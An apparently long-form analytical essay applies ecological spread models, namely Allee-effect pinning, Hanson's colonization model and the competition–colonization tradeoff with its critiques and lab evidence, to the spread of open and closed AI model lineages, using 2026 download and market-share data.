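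The outcome depends heavily on the size of the groups and on β. Two groups of 500 would each stay just above the threshold. With the high estimate of β, groups of 250 would be well above it, and with the low estimate even the undivided 1,000 would decline. The barrier also has to stop cooperation between groups, which is harder than stopping copies. Four groups that can still exchange discoveries would count as one large group in *p*(*N*), even if no weights passed between them.

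### Invasions that stall

The isolated groups in that example are an extreme case, because real barriers usually let some arrivals through. Hardin's bank analogy suggests that even one arrival is enough to doom the weaker competitor, since a single penny in the second bank eventually takes it over. This assumes that a penny earns the same rate of interest as a million dollars. With an Allee threshold, populations below a certain size shrink, so a few arrivals at a time might never establish themselves.

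Keitt, Lewis and Holt (2001), in *Allee Effects, Invasion Pinning, and Species’ Borders*, worked out when this happens. They compared a species spreading through continuous habitat with one spreading along a row of identical patches. For the row of patches, the population *N*ᵢ of patch *i* changes according to

dNᵢ/dt = d(Nᵢ₋₁ − 2Nᵢ + Nᵢ₊₁) + f(Nᵢ)

The first term is movement, in which a fraction *d* of each patch's population moves to each neighbour per unit of time. The second is local growth, which is positive when the patch's population is between a threshold *C* and its capacity *K*, and negative outside that range.

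In continuous habitat, an Allee effect can slow an invasion or turn it into a retreat, but it almost never holds the border in place. With the growth curve that Keitt and colleagues use, the species advances if *C* is less than half of *K*, retreats if it is more, and stays put only if it is exactly half, which is unlikely in nature.

Patches make it much easier for a border to stand still. If a full patch holds *K* individuals and a fraction *d* of them moves to each neighbour per unit of time, at most *dK* arrive in an empty patch next to it. Meanwhile, the small new population shrinks at a rate that depends on its size. If arrivals are slower than the fastest rate of shrinkage, the population stays below the threshold however long they continue. Keitt and colleagues call this pinning. When the threshold is a quarter of capacity and the growth parameter in their equation is 1.1, their condition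 guarantees pinning if *d* is below about 0.015. Somewhat higher rates can also pin the border, because patches at the edge lose emigrants and are not full.

Which patches are occupied then depends on history. In one simulation with *d* at 0.02, gaps of one or two empty patches between occupied ones filled up, but a gap of three stayed empty permanently, although all the patches were equally good. In another, on a grid, the population stayed where it was if it started in fewer than about 11 percent of the patches, and spread everywhere if it started in more. A temporary rise in movement can also have a lasting effect, because populations that get past the threshold remain after movement falls again. Briefly reopening a refuge's border could therefore do permanent damage.

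The mathematics is sound, but the paper's field evidence is suggestive at best. Keitt and colleagues cite outbreaks of the western tussock moth that stay confined even though suitable host plants grow beyond them, apparently because parasites and predators kill the moths where they are rare. They also note that birds introduced to New Zealand in larger numbers ended up with larger ranges. That fits their model, but the researchers who found the pattern thought competition might explain it. *Allee effects induce critical area for establishment in gypsy moth invasion* later examines the related prediction that an invader must occupy a large enough area as well as reach a high enough density.

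The distinction matters for AI because it separates barriers that delay a stronger lineage from those that hold it off indefinitely. Keitt and colleagues point out that, without a threshold, a species eventually fills all suitable habitat unless the barriers are absolute. If there is a threshold, a barrier that lets some individuals through may still be enough to stop the spread.

Whether AI lineages have thresholds of this kind depends on who runs them. A single copy of a small open-weight model works well on one graphics card without other copies nearby. Cooperating agents may have a threshold if Crawley and Tanaka's assumptions hold. Commercial lineages probably have one in many markets, because a provider with too few customers can't cover the fixed cost of its engineers.

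But a rich company can pay to get past that threshold. In the ecological model, patches receive arrivals only from their neighbours, at a rate those neighbours can sustain. A central supplier can launch a lineage in a new country with a thousand servers on the first day and run at a loss until it has enough customers. Thresholds are therefore more likely to stop small entrants than large ones. They also protect whichever lineage is already there, strong or weak, so a weaker lineage that loses a market may find it just as hard to return.

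### Distance

Distance itself hardly matters on Earth. A signal in an optical fibre reaches the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second, which is negligible in a transfer that takes several hours. The main barriers come from people or hardware.

Hosted access, however, would be useless for competing at other stars, because a signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest one and a reply takes as long again. Weights sent by radio could travel at the speed of light, but they could run only if a receiver and suitable computers were already there, which would require sending something physical first.

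Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, analysed what kind of colonist such an expansion would favour. The argument concerns advanced civilizations in general, not AI in particular. Colonists land "seeds" at places with resources, such as stars, build up a colony there, and send out more seeds. The number of successors that one colony can expect to deliver to the next destination is

G = R/(C × A)

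where *R* is what the colony has accumulated, after fixed costs, by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If every colony at the frontier delivered two surviving successors, some could launch earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. Those lineages would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This stops only when *G* falls to 1 and no strategy can travel faster without dying out. Frontier colonists end up with the highest average speed they can sustain, counting the time they spend at each stop. Growth at each stop is very large, and so is the loss of seeds between stops.

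How fast a lineage spreads can depend heavily on how long it stays at each star. Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart and all seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. A lineage that stays 100 years at each star moves 10 light-years every 120 years. One that stays only 30 years, and still launches enough seeds for one to survive, covers the same distance in 50 years. After 1,200 years, the first has travelled 100 light-years and the second 240.

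Hanson's conclusion depends on colonists differing in their values, acting independently and going through enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, questions the last condition. If colonists can make very long journeys from a few launch sites, there are few generations at the frontier, and competition between colonists might favour other strategies. A central authority that controlled every launch would also prevent the selection Hanson describes, for the same reason that selection for movement is weak while people decide where AI lineages go.

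Hanson also assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The model therefore favors speed, and it doesn't include slower colonists that are better at taking over occupied stars.

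## The competition–colonization tradeoff and its critics

The competition–colonization tradeoff, one of ecology's best-known explanations of coexistence, is the pattern in which better competitors are slower colonizers. The better competitor can take over occupied patches, but the weaker species can survive if it colonizes new ones fast enough to replace those it loses. A simple model gives how fast it must colonize, though it is less clear how many real species fit the model.

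### Before the tradeoff

Levins and Culver (1971) presented an early patch model of competition, with no tradeoff, in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*. They wanted to explain a pattern among predatory ants in Colorado. The species overlapped in their microhabitats less than expected, which suggested competition, yet all were rare and should hardly ever have met.

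In Levins and Culver's model, two species can share a patch, but each is more likely to die out there when the other is present. Both can persist in a region of identical patches, because local extinctions always leave some patches free. Competition can still have a large effect on rare species. A species that would occupy only 1 percent of patches on its own is barely replacing its losses, so even slight competition can eliminate it. If sharing a patch with a competitor doubles its rate of local extinction, a competitor in 1 percent of the patches can keep it out of the whole region. If the competitor only makes it harder for newcomers to settle, a competitor in 1 percent of the patches has to stop every newcomer there to have the same effect.

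The textbook chapter *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* credits the standard two-species model to a 1980 paper by the ecologist Alan Hastings. In this model, a patch holds one species at a time, and the stronger species replaces the weaker as soon as it arrives. Some later papers call these equations the Levins–Culver model, although Levins and Culver's 1971 paper does not include this immediate replacement.

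### How much faster the weaker species must be

Let *p*₁ be the fraction of patches that the stronger species occupies and *p*₂ the fraction that the weaker one occupies. They have colonization rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the same local loss rate *m*. Then

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The equation for the stronger species is Levins's one-species equation, because the stronger species can colonize patches held by the weaker species as easily as empty ones. The weaker species therefore has no effect on the stronger, which settles at *p*₁ = 1 − *m*/*c*₁. The weaker species can colonize only empty patches, and it loses patches through both local loss (*mp*₂) and displacement by the stronger species (*c*₁*p*₁*p*₂).

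To see whether the weaker species can survive, suppose it starts with very few patches while the stronger one is at equilibrium. A fraction *m*/*c*₁ of all patches is then empty, so each of the weaker species' patches founds new ones at rate *c*₂*m*/*c*₁. Each is lost at rate *m* + *c*₁*p*₁. Since *c*₁*p*₁ = *c*₁ − *m*, this adds up to exactly *c*₁. The weaker species therefore spreads if *c*₂*m*/*c*₁ is larger than *c*₁, or

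c₂ > c₁²/m

The square appears because a higher *c*₁ does two kinds of damage. It leaves fewer empty patches, and it makes displacement more frequent.

Take *m* = 0.1, *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₂ = 0.8 per year. The threshold is 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, so the weaker species survives. The stronger species occupies 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 50 percent of the patches. Setting the second equation to zero gives

p₂ = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂ = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

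so the weaker species occupies 25 percent, and the other 25 percent are empty. Each year the weaker species colonizes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 of all patches. It loses 0.025 to local loss and another 0.025 to displacement, which balances.

The weaker species can die out even if it colonizes faster than the stronger one. With *c*₂ = 0.3, it would fill two thirds of the patches if it were alone. Alongside the stronger species, each of its patches founds only 0.15 new ones per year and is lost at a rate of 0.2 per year, so it dies out. To survive, it must colonize more than twice as fast as the stronger species.

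The weaker species also depends on local losses, even though it suffers them itself. If *m* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.8, the stronger species expands to 75 percent of the patches, and the weaker one disappears. If *m* rises to 0.2, the stronger species disappears. Both persist only if *m* is between 0.05 and 0.2. For AI lineages, local losses include shutdowns and model retirements. If the same ecological model applied, weaker lineages would do worse in a more stable industry.

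The two species need not have the same loss rate. Cummings, Dahlin and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes*, give the general condition, which is

c₂ > c₁(c₁ + m₂ − m₁)/m₁

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the local loss rates of the stronger and weaker species. If the weaker species in the example loses patches at 0.2 per year instead of 0.1, the colonization rate it needs rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Cummings and colleagues also confirmed that the two species return to this equilibrium after a small disturbance. They divided the possible positive rates into 16 regions and tested a point in each. Stable coexistence occurred only in the two regions where the condition holds and the stronger species can persist by itself.

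### Adding more species

In 1994, David Tilman extended the model to any number of species. According to *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, Tilman's group was studying prairie plants in Minnesota that competed strongly for only one resource, soil nitrogen. Simple theory predicted that the best competitors, the grasses little bluestem and big bluestem, would exclude all the other plants. But the plots these grasses dominated were the most diverse, and weaker competitors were the first to become common in abandoned fields. Both observations suggested that differences in dispersal might matter.

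In Tilman's version every species can take patches from all weaker ones and loses patches to all stronger ones. If the best competitor occupies a fraction *d* of the patches, and each species after it occupies the same fraction of what the stronger ones leave, the species ranked *i* needs the colonization rate

cᵢ = m/(1 − d)^(2i − 1)

The two species in the example fit this rule with *d* = 0.5. A third species would need a rate of 3.2 to occupy half of the remaining quarter, and a fourth would need 12.8. A tenth would need about 52,000, so each of its patches would have to be able to found 52,000 others a year. The requirement is much milder if the best competitor occupies only 20 percent of the patches, because each species then has to be only 56 percent faster than the one above it.

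A species also excludes any weaker competitor that is only slightly faster. In the example, the stronger species has a rate of 0.2 and excludes weaker ones with rates up to 0.4. The weaker species, at 0.8, excludes any still weaker species with a rate up to 1.6. *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off* (Miller, Clenet and colleagues, 2024) calls these ranges niche shadows. The equations imply that if a species needs a rate above *L* to survive and has a rate of *c*, the next weaker species needs a rate above *c*²/*L*. A species that barely survives therefore casts a short shadow. With a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the weaker species in the example would occupy only 10 percent of the patches and exclude competitors only up to a rate of 0.625.

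Because of these shadows, a community of many species seems to need carefully spaced colonization rates. Miller and colleagues tested this by drawing rates at random for pools of two to more than a thousand species, ranking slower colonizers as better competitors, and working out which species would persist. On average, about half did under each of the four very different probability distributions they used.

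The proportion stays the same because two effects cancel. A larger pool has more species that cast shadows, but the rates are closer together, so each shadow is shorter. On average, each survivor excludes one other species. In a large pool, the number of survivors is close to what you would get by keeping the best competitor and tossing a coin for each of the rest. Out of 1,000 species, between 450 and 550 almost always survive. In a pool of 20, the chance that all survive is about one in half a million. The survivors are no more likely to be good competitors than good colonizers, but their rates are more evenly spaced than those of a random selection would be.

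The same community forms whether the species arrive together or one at a time, as long as they come from a fixed pool and can keep trying to colonize. De Laender (2023), in *Assembly in metacommunities driven by a competition-colonization tradeoff*, a commentary on a draft of the work, points out that this would change if early arrivals had an advantage. The community would then depend on the order of arrival, and it is uncertain how many species would survive.

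Diversity grows much more slowly if new species arise one by one. Miller and colleagues proved that after *k* attempted invasions the average number of species is at least log(*k*/2 + 1). With a natural logarithm, that is about 6 after a thousand attempts and 13 after a million. Their simulations produced substantially more species than this minimum, but the number grew at the same pace. New AI lineages appear over time rather than coming from a fixed pool, so this slower growth is probably the closer comparison.

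Miller and colleagues show that the rates don't have to be finely tuned for many species to coexist, provided weaker competitors are always faster colonizers. They built this tradeoff into every pool, so none of this shows that real species have it.

### Habitat loss and extinction debt

The tradeoff has a surprising consequence when part of the habitat disappears. If a fraction *D* of all patches is permanently destroyed, colonists that land there are wasted. The open fraction in each equation shrinks by *D*, and the stronger species settles at

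p₁ = 1 − D − m/c₁

It dies out when *D* reaches 1 − *m*/*c*₁, which is the fraction of patches it occupied before the destruction. In the example that is 50 percent. The weaker species, meanwhile, loses some habitat but also suffers less displacement. Its equilibrium is

p₂ = 1 − D − p₁ − m/c₂ − (c₁/c₂)p₁

With half the patches destroyed and *p*₁ = 0, this comes to 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The table gives the equilibrium for several levels of destruction. All figures are percentages of the original patches.

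| Destroyed | Stronger species | Weaker species | Habitable but empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 75 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The weaker species gains from patch destruction until its rival is gone. It then declines, and it disappears when 87.5 percent of the patches are destroyed.

In the many-species model in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994), increasing destruction eliminates species in order, from the best competitor to the worst. Each further loss of habitat also causes more extinctions if the habitat is already fragmented. The paper drew attention to the loss of the best competitors because conservationists often assume that dominant species are safe.

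These extinctions take time, which is why Tilman and colleagues call them a debt. Suppose a random half of the patches in the example is destroyed overnight. The stronger species still occupies half of the remaining patches, so a survey of them would show no change. But it no longer replaces its losses, and its share of the original patches falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent after 20 years and about 4 percent after a century. The decline is slow because destroying half the patches is only just enough to cause extinction. If 60 percent are destroyed, the stronger species falls to 1 percent after a century.

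Ecologists now use the term more broadly. Figueiredo and colleagues (2019) apply it to any delayed extinction after a disturbance, including cases where a population survives for a long time below the size it needs to persist. They stress that the delay also gives conservationists time to prevent the extinction.

The effect of habitat destruction depends on its pattern as well as its amount. Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, notes that the model treats destroyed patches as finely scattered among the others, so every surviving patch loses the same share of its colonists. Loehle compares this with a 100 by 100 grid in which a single block of 30 by 30 cells is destroyed and seeds travel only to neighbouring cells. Nine percent of the habitat is gone, but only the 120 surviving cells bordering the block lose colonists. If each loses half, the remaining habitat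 loses only 0.66 percent of its colonists overall. The model therefore overstates the risk when destruction is concentrated in one place and large areas remain intact.

Repeated damage that patches recover from, such as slash-and-burn farming, raises *m* but leaves *D* at zero. Loehle argues that this is even worse for the best competitors. In the example, the stronger species dies out once such damage doubles its loss rate from 0.1 to 0.2, while the weaker one still colonizes four times as fast as it loses patches.

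### Can arrivals displace residents?

All these results assume that a stronger species takes over a weaker one's patch as soon as it arrives. In *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead; long live the competition-colonization trade-off*, Yu and Wilson (2001) object that this is often false when a patch holds only one individual, since a tree seed cannot displace a grown tree. They found that if young plants can compete only for places where an adult has died of other causes, the tradeoff alone does not allow both species to persist, but that coexistence is possible under additional conditions.

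The outcome of the example depends heavily on displacement, as a simplified version shows. Suppose residents always keep their patches and each vacancy goes to whichever species arrives first. The weaker species then fills 87.5 percent of the patches and leaves 12.5 percent empty. Each patch of the stronger species founds only 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 new ones a year and is lost at a rate of 0.1. The stronger species dies out because it can't make up these losses by taking occupied patches.

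Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2006), in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, replied that the tradeoff "is not dead". They relaxed the standard model's assumptions that the stronger species always wins and that residents have no advantage. Adler (2006), in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, notes that earlier studies seem to have considered only cases in which a competitor's patch is either completely open or completely closed to the stronger species.

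To see what lies between these extremes, let *e* be the probability that a colonist of the stronger species displaces a resident of the weaker one. The standard model has *e* = 1. With the rates in the example, the weaker species can always invade. The stronger one can invade only if

0.2 × (0.125 + 0.875e) > 0.1

which means that *e* has to be above about 0.43. Both species therefore persist even if more than half of the attempted takeovers fail.

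Calcagno and colleagues found that an advantage for residents limits how different the species can be. In the same calculation, if 45 percent of takeovers succeed, the weaker species needs a colonization rate above 0.29, instead of 0.4 in the standard model, so the residents' advantage helps it survive. But if its rate is above 1.1, it fills so many patches that the stronger species can no longer get in. The standard model has no such upper limit. Relaxing the other assumption, that the better competitor always wins, made coexistence less likely in their analysis and introduced a minimum colonization rate below which it is impossible.

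Yu and Wilson are right that the tradeoff fails without displacement, but their objection doesn't rule it out where displacement happens often enough. How often it happens depends partly on patch size. A seed can't replace a tree, but a few immigrants may well replace an island's whole population over several generations. The assumption of displacement may suit AI better than it suits forests, since an operator can quickly replace one model with another on the same server. But the operator has to choose to do this, so *e* would depend on contracts and habits as well as on performance.

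Displacement can also succeed but take a long time. *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* describes a model that Pacala and Rees published in 1998, in which the two species share a patch for a while before the stronger one uses up the resources. A fast-growing weaker species can reproduce during this period. It doesn't even need to be the better colonizer. If both species reach every patch constantly, and the stronger excludes the weaker from a shared patch at rate γ, the fraction of patches where both live is

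m/(γ + m)

With *m* = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, exclusion takes ten years on average and half the patches contain both species. If exclusion takes about ten weeks (γ = 5), only 2 percent do.

This mechanism reverses the prediction about which species habitat loss eliminates. In the chapter's simulations, destroying 60 percent of the habitat eliminates the stronger species when the two coexist through the tradeoff. When they coexist because exclusion is slow, the weaker species disappears instead, even when 70 percent is destroyed. Anyone trying to protect the vulnerable species would therefore first need to know why the two coexist.

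### Why abundances cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to test the tradeoff by counting how many patches each species occupies, since colonization rates and competitive rank are much harder to measure. Alan Hastings returned to the model 45 years later and showed, with two colleagues, that this cannot work. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, ran the usual calculation in reverse. They started from the abundances and a ranking of the species, and solved for the colonization rates that would produce them. With *m* set to 1, the answer is

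cᵢ = 1/[(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁)(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ)]

The two factors are the fraction of patches not occupied by stronger species and the fraction occupied by neither stronger species nor species *i*.

For the running example, with abundances of 50 and 25 percent, the formula gives

c₁ = 1/(1 × 0.5) = 2

c₂ = 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8

These are the original rates of 0.2 and 0.8, multiplied by ten because *m* is now 1 instead of 0.1.

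If an ecologist mistook the less common species for the stronger competitor, the formula would still give a rate for each species, 1.33 for the one with 25 percent of the patches and 5.33 for the one with 50 percent. Putting these rates into the two-species model produces the same abundances. In both versions the weaker competitor colonizes four times as fast as the stronger, but the two species have swapped roles.

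The same is true of any number of species in any ranking, provided some patches are empty. The formula always assigns faster colonization to weaker competitors, so it produces a tradeoff whether or not one exists. The best competitor can be the most common species or the rarest. Hastings and colleagues note that this seems to contradict earlier work that linked abundance to competitive rank. The model is consistent with Tilman's prairie grasses, where the best competitors were the most common, but it would also have been consistent with the opposite pattern.

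More flexible models have the same problem. If residents can sometimes resist displacement, as in the model of Calcagno and colleagues, there are more unknown rates than abundances, so many combinations of rates fit the same data. Researchers therefore have to measure which species displace which and how fast each one spreads, or run experiments that change the conditions and observe the results.

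### Evidence from fields and laboratories

A tradeoff between competing and colonizing does not by itself show that species coexist because of it. In the running example, a weaker species with a rate of 0.3 fits the tradeoff and still dies out. A convincing test would show that weaker competitors spread faster than stronger ones, that this speed is enough for them to persist, and that they disappear when they lose this advantage.

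Many field studies have not found the tradeoff. Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006) list several in *On testing the competition-colonization tradeoff in a multispecies assemblage*, and suggest that differences between places may hide the pattern or that it may not exist in the expected form. A 2004 study by Clark and colleagues, described in *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, compared trees in deciduous forests and found no evidence that species typical of young forest dispersed better than the others. Miller and colleagues, however, cite evidence for the tradeoff in plants, bacteria, fungi, birds and insects, though they call the test results mixed.

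Experiments on tiny aquatic organisms can measure colonization directly. In *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014) joined six 100-millilitre bottles in a row with short tubes, put 500 individuals of one species in the first, and recorded how long the species took to reach the last. Earlier work suggested that two small, fast species, *Paramecium* and *Colpidium*, were good colonizers, and that the larger *Blepharisma* and *Philodina* were good competitors. The speeds were consistent with this ranking, as the small species were fastest, *Blepharisma* took about 20 days, and *Philodina* took up to 66.

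But the experiment was designed to test whether these speeds stay the same when competitors are present, as the patch model assumes. For two of the four species, they didn't. *Colpidium* spread faster with one competitor than alone, and *Philodina*, the slowest species, spread faster with three. The other two showed no significant change. Jeganmohan and colleagues had expected only the good colonizers to speed up, not *Philodina*. The experiment had few replicates, and some were lost to contamination. It also ended once the species had spread, so it measured colonization but not coexistence. Still, it suggests that rates measured on one species at a time may be wrong for a community.

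Bacteria multiply quickly enough to show competition and colonization together. In *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022) built landscapes that were each a row of 85 square chambers, a tenth of a millimetre wide and joined by narrow corridors. They introduced *Escherichia coli* at one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at the other, and filmed 72 of these landscapes for up to 48 hours. *E. coli* spread first, and *P. aeruginosa* followed more slowly and displaced it from many chambers.

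In shaken flasks, which have no spatial structure, *P. aeruginosa* took over completely within 36 hours, even when it started with a tenth as many cells as *E. coli*. In the landscapes, its average share rose to about 80 percent after 12 hours and then fell to about 65 percent. Late in the experiment, the most common type of chamber contained only one of the two species, as the patch model assumes.

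The comparison with the flasks supports the idea that spatial structure helped *E. coli*, but not that the tradeoff was the only reason. *E. coli* also formed clumps that blocked *P. aeruginosa* in the corridors, giving early arrivals an advantage that the standard model leaves out. Wetherington and colleagues saw *P. aeruginosa* eventually break through some of these clumps, and in that sense they describe the coexistence as temporary. Both species also persisted in long channels with no chambers or corridors, in roughly equal numbers, so *E. coli* did better without patches than with them. The relevant difference in the flasks was the lack of any lasting separation between places, rather than the lack of patches.

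Livingston, Matias and colleagues (2012) ran an earlier laboratory test of the tradeoff with bacteria, reported in *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*. According to Wetherington and colleagues, the experiment kept strains of *P. aeruginosa* in separate, well-mixed wells, the researchers moved bacteria between the wells themselves, and the strains coexisted. This setup is closer to the patch model, because the bacteria could not block the route between wells. It is also closer to how most AI lineages move today, because people decide where they go.

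Parasites are a natural version of the same system, since each host is a patch that eventually dies. In 2016, Mordecai and colleagues studied trematodes, a group of parasitic flatworms, by combining the species' abundances with an established ranking of which species beat which. According to Hastings and colleagues' summary, the tradeoff at least partly explained the abundances, but other factors were needed too. The study's title names one candidate, differences between places. Hastings and colleagues add that their formula could show the tradeoff to be sufficient by itself. That would be a weak result, because the formula can fit any abundances. But because the ranking is known, the formula also predicts how fast each species would have to colonize new hosts, which researchers could compare with measured rates.

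## Whether AI lineages trade strength against spread

No one has measured colonization rates for AI lineages as ecologists have for protists, and market shares can't be used to infer them, because the tradeoff model can fit any set of abundances. Researchers can, however, check whether AI lineages meet the model's five premises. The competitors must have a stable ranking. The stronger one must displace the weaker on arrival but spread more slowly. Patches must keep becoming vacant, and the weaker competitor must reach them first. Each premise is true of some AI lineages in some places, but there is little sign that all five are true at once anywhere.

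### Which lineage is the stronger competitor

Closed models appear clearly ahead of open-weight models in general ability. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models hold the top four places on a composite benchmark index for 1 September 2026, and open-weight models the next four. The leading open models match a given closed model's scores two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. By then the closed developers have usually released stronger models, so the gap persists although both groups keep improving.

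How open models rank against closed ones depends on the task. Mozilla notes that the open-weight Kimi K3 entered at first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. It was half a point behind an OpenAI model on a test of work in a computer terminal. On expert-graded professional work, it trailed Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means losing about 63 percent of comparisons. The gap is much wider in scientific research, where 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on one benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent, and most of the open models tested scored less than 10 percent.

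Competitive strength also depends on more than capability. Ecologists rank competitors by which one takes patches from the other, and customers choosing a model consider price as well as scores. On a software engineering test that 凤凰网 describes, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of tasks at $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41. GLM-5.3 is probably the stronger competitor for a customer with many such tasks, but it is not a competitor for a laboratory with a hard research problem. A ranking of lineages may hold for one kind of work, but no single ranking holds across all patches, which points towards species sorting.

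### The case for a tradeoff

The best evidence for a tradeoff comes from copies of weights. Anyone may copy an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only where its developer allows. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba made only 54 of these conversions.

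Small models also spread much further than large ones. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because many of the small models don't compete with chatbots. The most prominent, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers for search engines and had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves such models out and tracks about 1,500 language models. Those with under 10 billion parameters still make up about 75 percent of downloads.

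Their counts for the Qwen2.5 family isolate the effect of size fairly well, since one developer released all these models in the same generation.

| Parameters (billions) | Downloads by 23 May 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 | 175 |
| 3 | 89.4 |
| 7 | 133.8 |
| 14 | 37.6 |
| 32 | 22.2 |
| 72 | 6.7 |

Downloads fall by a factor of 26 as model size increases from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But the smallest model has a quarter as many downloads as the next smallest, perhaps because it is too weak for most uses.

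On-device models are the clearest example of spread that large models can't match. High-end Android phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp contain Google's Gemini Nano (ケータイ Watch, *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？*, 2026). Google also adapted a small open model, Gemma 4 E2B, to run offline on its Pixel phones (Bonggolto, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, 2026). Apple went further with macOS 27, which put a model on every Mac that can run Apple Intelligence. That model has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time (Simon, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, 2026). Some small models also work where there is no signal and hosted ones can't run. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone.

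Yet these devices also show the main weakness in the case, which is that a lineage with models of every size largely avoids the tradeoff between strength and size that individual models face. When a developer distils its large model into a small one, the lineage can compete through the large model and spread through the small one. Google, for example, makes both frontier models and Gemini Nano. Apple says its Mac model was "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and the new Siri relies on Gemini-powered models, as Bhatia (2026) reports in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*.

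For open lineages too, product range may affect spread more than competitive weakness does. Moonshot publishes almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba publishes Qwen models of all sizes. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, Qwen models were downloaded about two billion times from January to July, about 55 times as often as Moonshot's.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many copies are running, though. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated tests inflate the totals for small models. A company that downloads a large model once and installs it on a thousand servers adds only one download to the count. AI World points out that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 look very popular when each user counts only once.

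Counts of derived models are harder to inflate, since someone has to make each model. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. The total passed 170,000 by late November, as expected at that rate. But *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own August figure as more than 300,000. The two counts must define a derivative differently or cover different sites. Neither shows how many of these models anyone still runs.

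### The case against

Hosted access lets a large model spread without anyone installing it. Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models. Lambert and Brand note that its downloads were not comparably high. A closed provider can likewise offer a new model to all its existing customers on the day of release. Anyone with a connection and permission to use the service can therefore get the strongest models as quickly as the weakest.

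A strong model can also be open. Kimi K3 is among the most capable models in the world at some tasks, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. The strongest models are closed because their developers chose to keep the weights secret, and a developer can change that policy in a day. Ecological tradeoffs are harder to escape, because a plant that puts more into each seed usually has to make fewer of them.

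One could test whether weakness itself helps a lineage spread by comparing open models of the same size. Lambert and Brand come close to this by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age, so a score of 1 means equal downloads. GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days, while GLM 4.7, its predecessor from the same developer and size class, stayed below 1 throughout. The better model spread far faster, which is the reverse of the tradeoff. Lambert and Brand suggest this is because people who want an open model usually pick the best available, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. One pair of models is weak evidence, and fashion or a better launch could explain the difference.

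Low prices only partly explain the spread of open models. Tunguz (2025) reported that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, yet their share of OpenRouter traffic had stayed around 22 to 25 percent for most of the year. According to Mozilla's figures, by August 2026 eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open. Open models were already much cheaper in 2025, so something else must have changed, most likely that they became good enough for more of the work. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily compare models, so they probably respond to price and quality faster than the general public.

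A model's openness determines whether outsiders can copy it, and its size strongly affects how many machines can run it. With openness and size held constant, there is no good evidence that weaker lineages spread faster.

### Slow and partial displacement

Displacement can be quick where customers choose a model for each request. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4 percent of open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025. By August they had dropped out of the monthly top ten, and Lambert and Brand have no figures for models below that. But into 2026, about a tenth of new derived models on Hugging Face were still based on Llama. Developers who have built tools and training methods around a set of weights have more to lose by switching.

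Older models can last even longer inside finished products. According to The AI Wire, no model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. Similarly, within the DeepSeek lineage, the older V3 and R1 models together received more requests than the later V3.2 in the sample of hosted requests in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).

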